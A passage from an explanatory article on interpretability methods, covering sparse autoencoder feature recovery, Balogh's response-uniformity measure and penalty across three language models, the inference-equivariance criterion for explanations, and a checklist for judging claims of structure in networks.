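Their artificial data show that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct atoms either. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 directions. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three SAE types recovered 7–9%, mostly those of the most common features, as Peng and colleagues' recovery principle predicts.

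Another control is to train the dictionary as usual on a randomised network, because an untrained network can already contain a circle. Sun's untrained network, for example, contained one for hue.

### Finding blind spots

A dictionary can be stable and score well but barely respond to a change that matters, such as a dose of 3 becoming a dose of 8. Balogh's symmetry-matching condition rules out only the extreme case, in which such a change leaves all latents exactly as they were. For weaker failures, Balogh uses the relative response. If z and z′ are the latents before and after edit i, it is

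Dᵢ = ‖z′ − z‖ / ‖z‖.

For K edits of the same type with average response D̄, the Gini coefficient is

V = Σ |Dᵢ − Dⱼ| / (2K²D̄), summing over all i and j.

Suppose four edits produce responses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. The average is 0.25. Three pairs differ by 0.6, and the sum counts each pair twice, so it equals 3.6. Dividing by 2 × 16 × 0.25 = 8 gives V = 0.45. Responses ten times smaller would also give 0.45, so interpreting the coefficient also requires knowing the size of the weakest responses.

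Balogh's penalty raised the weakest fifth of responses and lowered V by 0.29 in GPT-2, 0.23 in Gemma 2 and 0.24 in Qwen 2.5. The share of edits with responses below the standard SAE's 20th percentile fell from 20% to zero in GPT-2 and Qwen and to 5.5% in Gemma. Responses also rose for 72 kinds of edit that Balogh had not used in training.

A larger response isn't always better. The training edits included typing errors and synonyms, which usually shouldn't matter, and Gemma's average response to typing errors more than tripled. Balogh therefore tested whether the distance between latents separates meaningful edits from harmless rewordings. The AUROC rose by 0.037 in Gemma and 0.048 in Qwen, and didn't clearly change in GPT-2.

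Balogh cautions that uniform responses do not necessarily make the latents more useful. The penalty sometimes did harm when a standard SAE already preserved a distinction well. AUROC for probes of the number of doses fell by 0.04 to 0.16 across the three models. Training with the penalty on negation alone lowered Qwen's AUROC for negation from 1.00 to 0.81.

### Translating and reasoning in either order

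These checks concern the dictionary, but a reader also needs to know when an explanation based on it is right. In January 2026, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, proposed a criterion they call *inference equivariance*. Let f be the model, h a person's way of reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's terms into the person's. The explanation passes if

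τ(f(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

Suppose someone explains a model's answers about weekdays as arithmetic on a dial, with Monday as 1 and Sunday as 7. For "two days from Monday", translating Monday into a number gives 1, and adding 2 gives 3. The model answers "Wednesday", which also translates to 3. Checking that the two results match has the same form as the test for a symmetry acting on activations, with the translation from days to numbers in place of a rotation.

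A wrong explanation can meet this criterion. For example, counting around a dial of seven and adding in base 10 before converting the result to a weekday always give the same answer, so either explanation would meet it. Feucht and colleagues argue that Llama uses base-10 addition. Distinguishing the two methods requires experiments on the model's internal activity.

Barbiero and colleagues accept that predicting a model's output is not enough for understanding it. They also point out that nobody can check every input, since there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible black-and-white images of just 10 × 10 pixels. They therefore add further conditions, including that the model must compute its answer in a way the user can reason about, such as a weighted sum. In their view, SAEs fail this condition, as do other methods that place no limit on how a network gets from concepts to answers.

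A follow-up, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), turns such conditions into measurable constraints for a particular user. One constraint is that the output must not change unless the concepts do. To test this on an SAE, a researcher could hold the latents fixed, change the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and see whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the latents leave out something the model uses.

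### A checklist for claims of structure

Someone reading a paper that claims to have found circles, blocks, trees or symmetries in a network can ask:

- Does the structure reappear with other seeds and dictionary sizes? For blocks, the comparison should be between subspaces.
- Could the method have returned anything else? A parent for every latent in a tree is not a discovery.
- Does the structure disappear in an untrained network, in the raw input or with shuffled labels?
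- How well does a dictionary with random atoms score on the same test?
- Does a simpler tool do as well, such as logistic regression on the activations or thresholded neurons?
- Is the improvement larger than the variation between training runs?
- Does the paper report both probing and reconstruction? Equivariant SAEs often improved the first and worsened the second.
- If one matrix is supposed to represent a transformation, does applying it change the network's output correctly? Sun's random decoys scored well on a measure that ignored this.
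- Do the latents respond to the changes that matter, and less to harmless ones?
- Does moving an activation along the proposed structure change the model's behaviour as predicted, and more accurately than a simpler edit of the same size?
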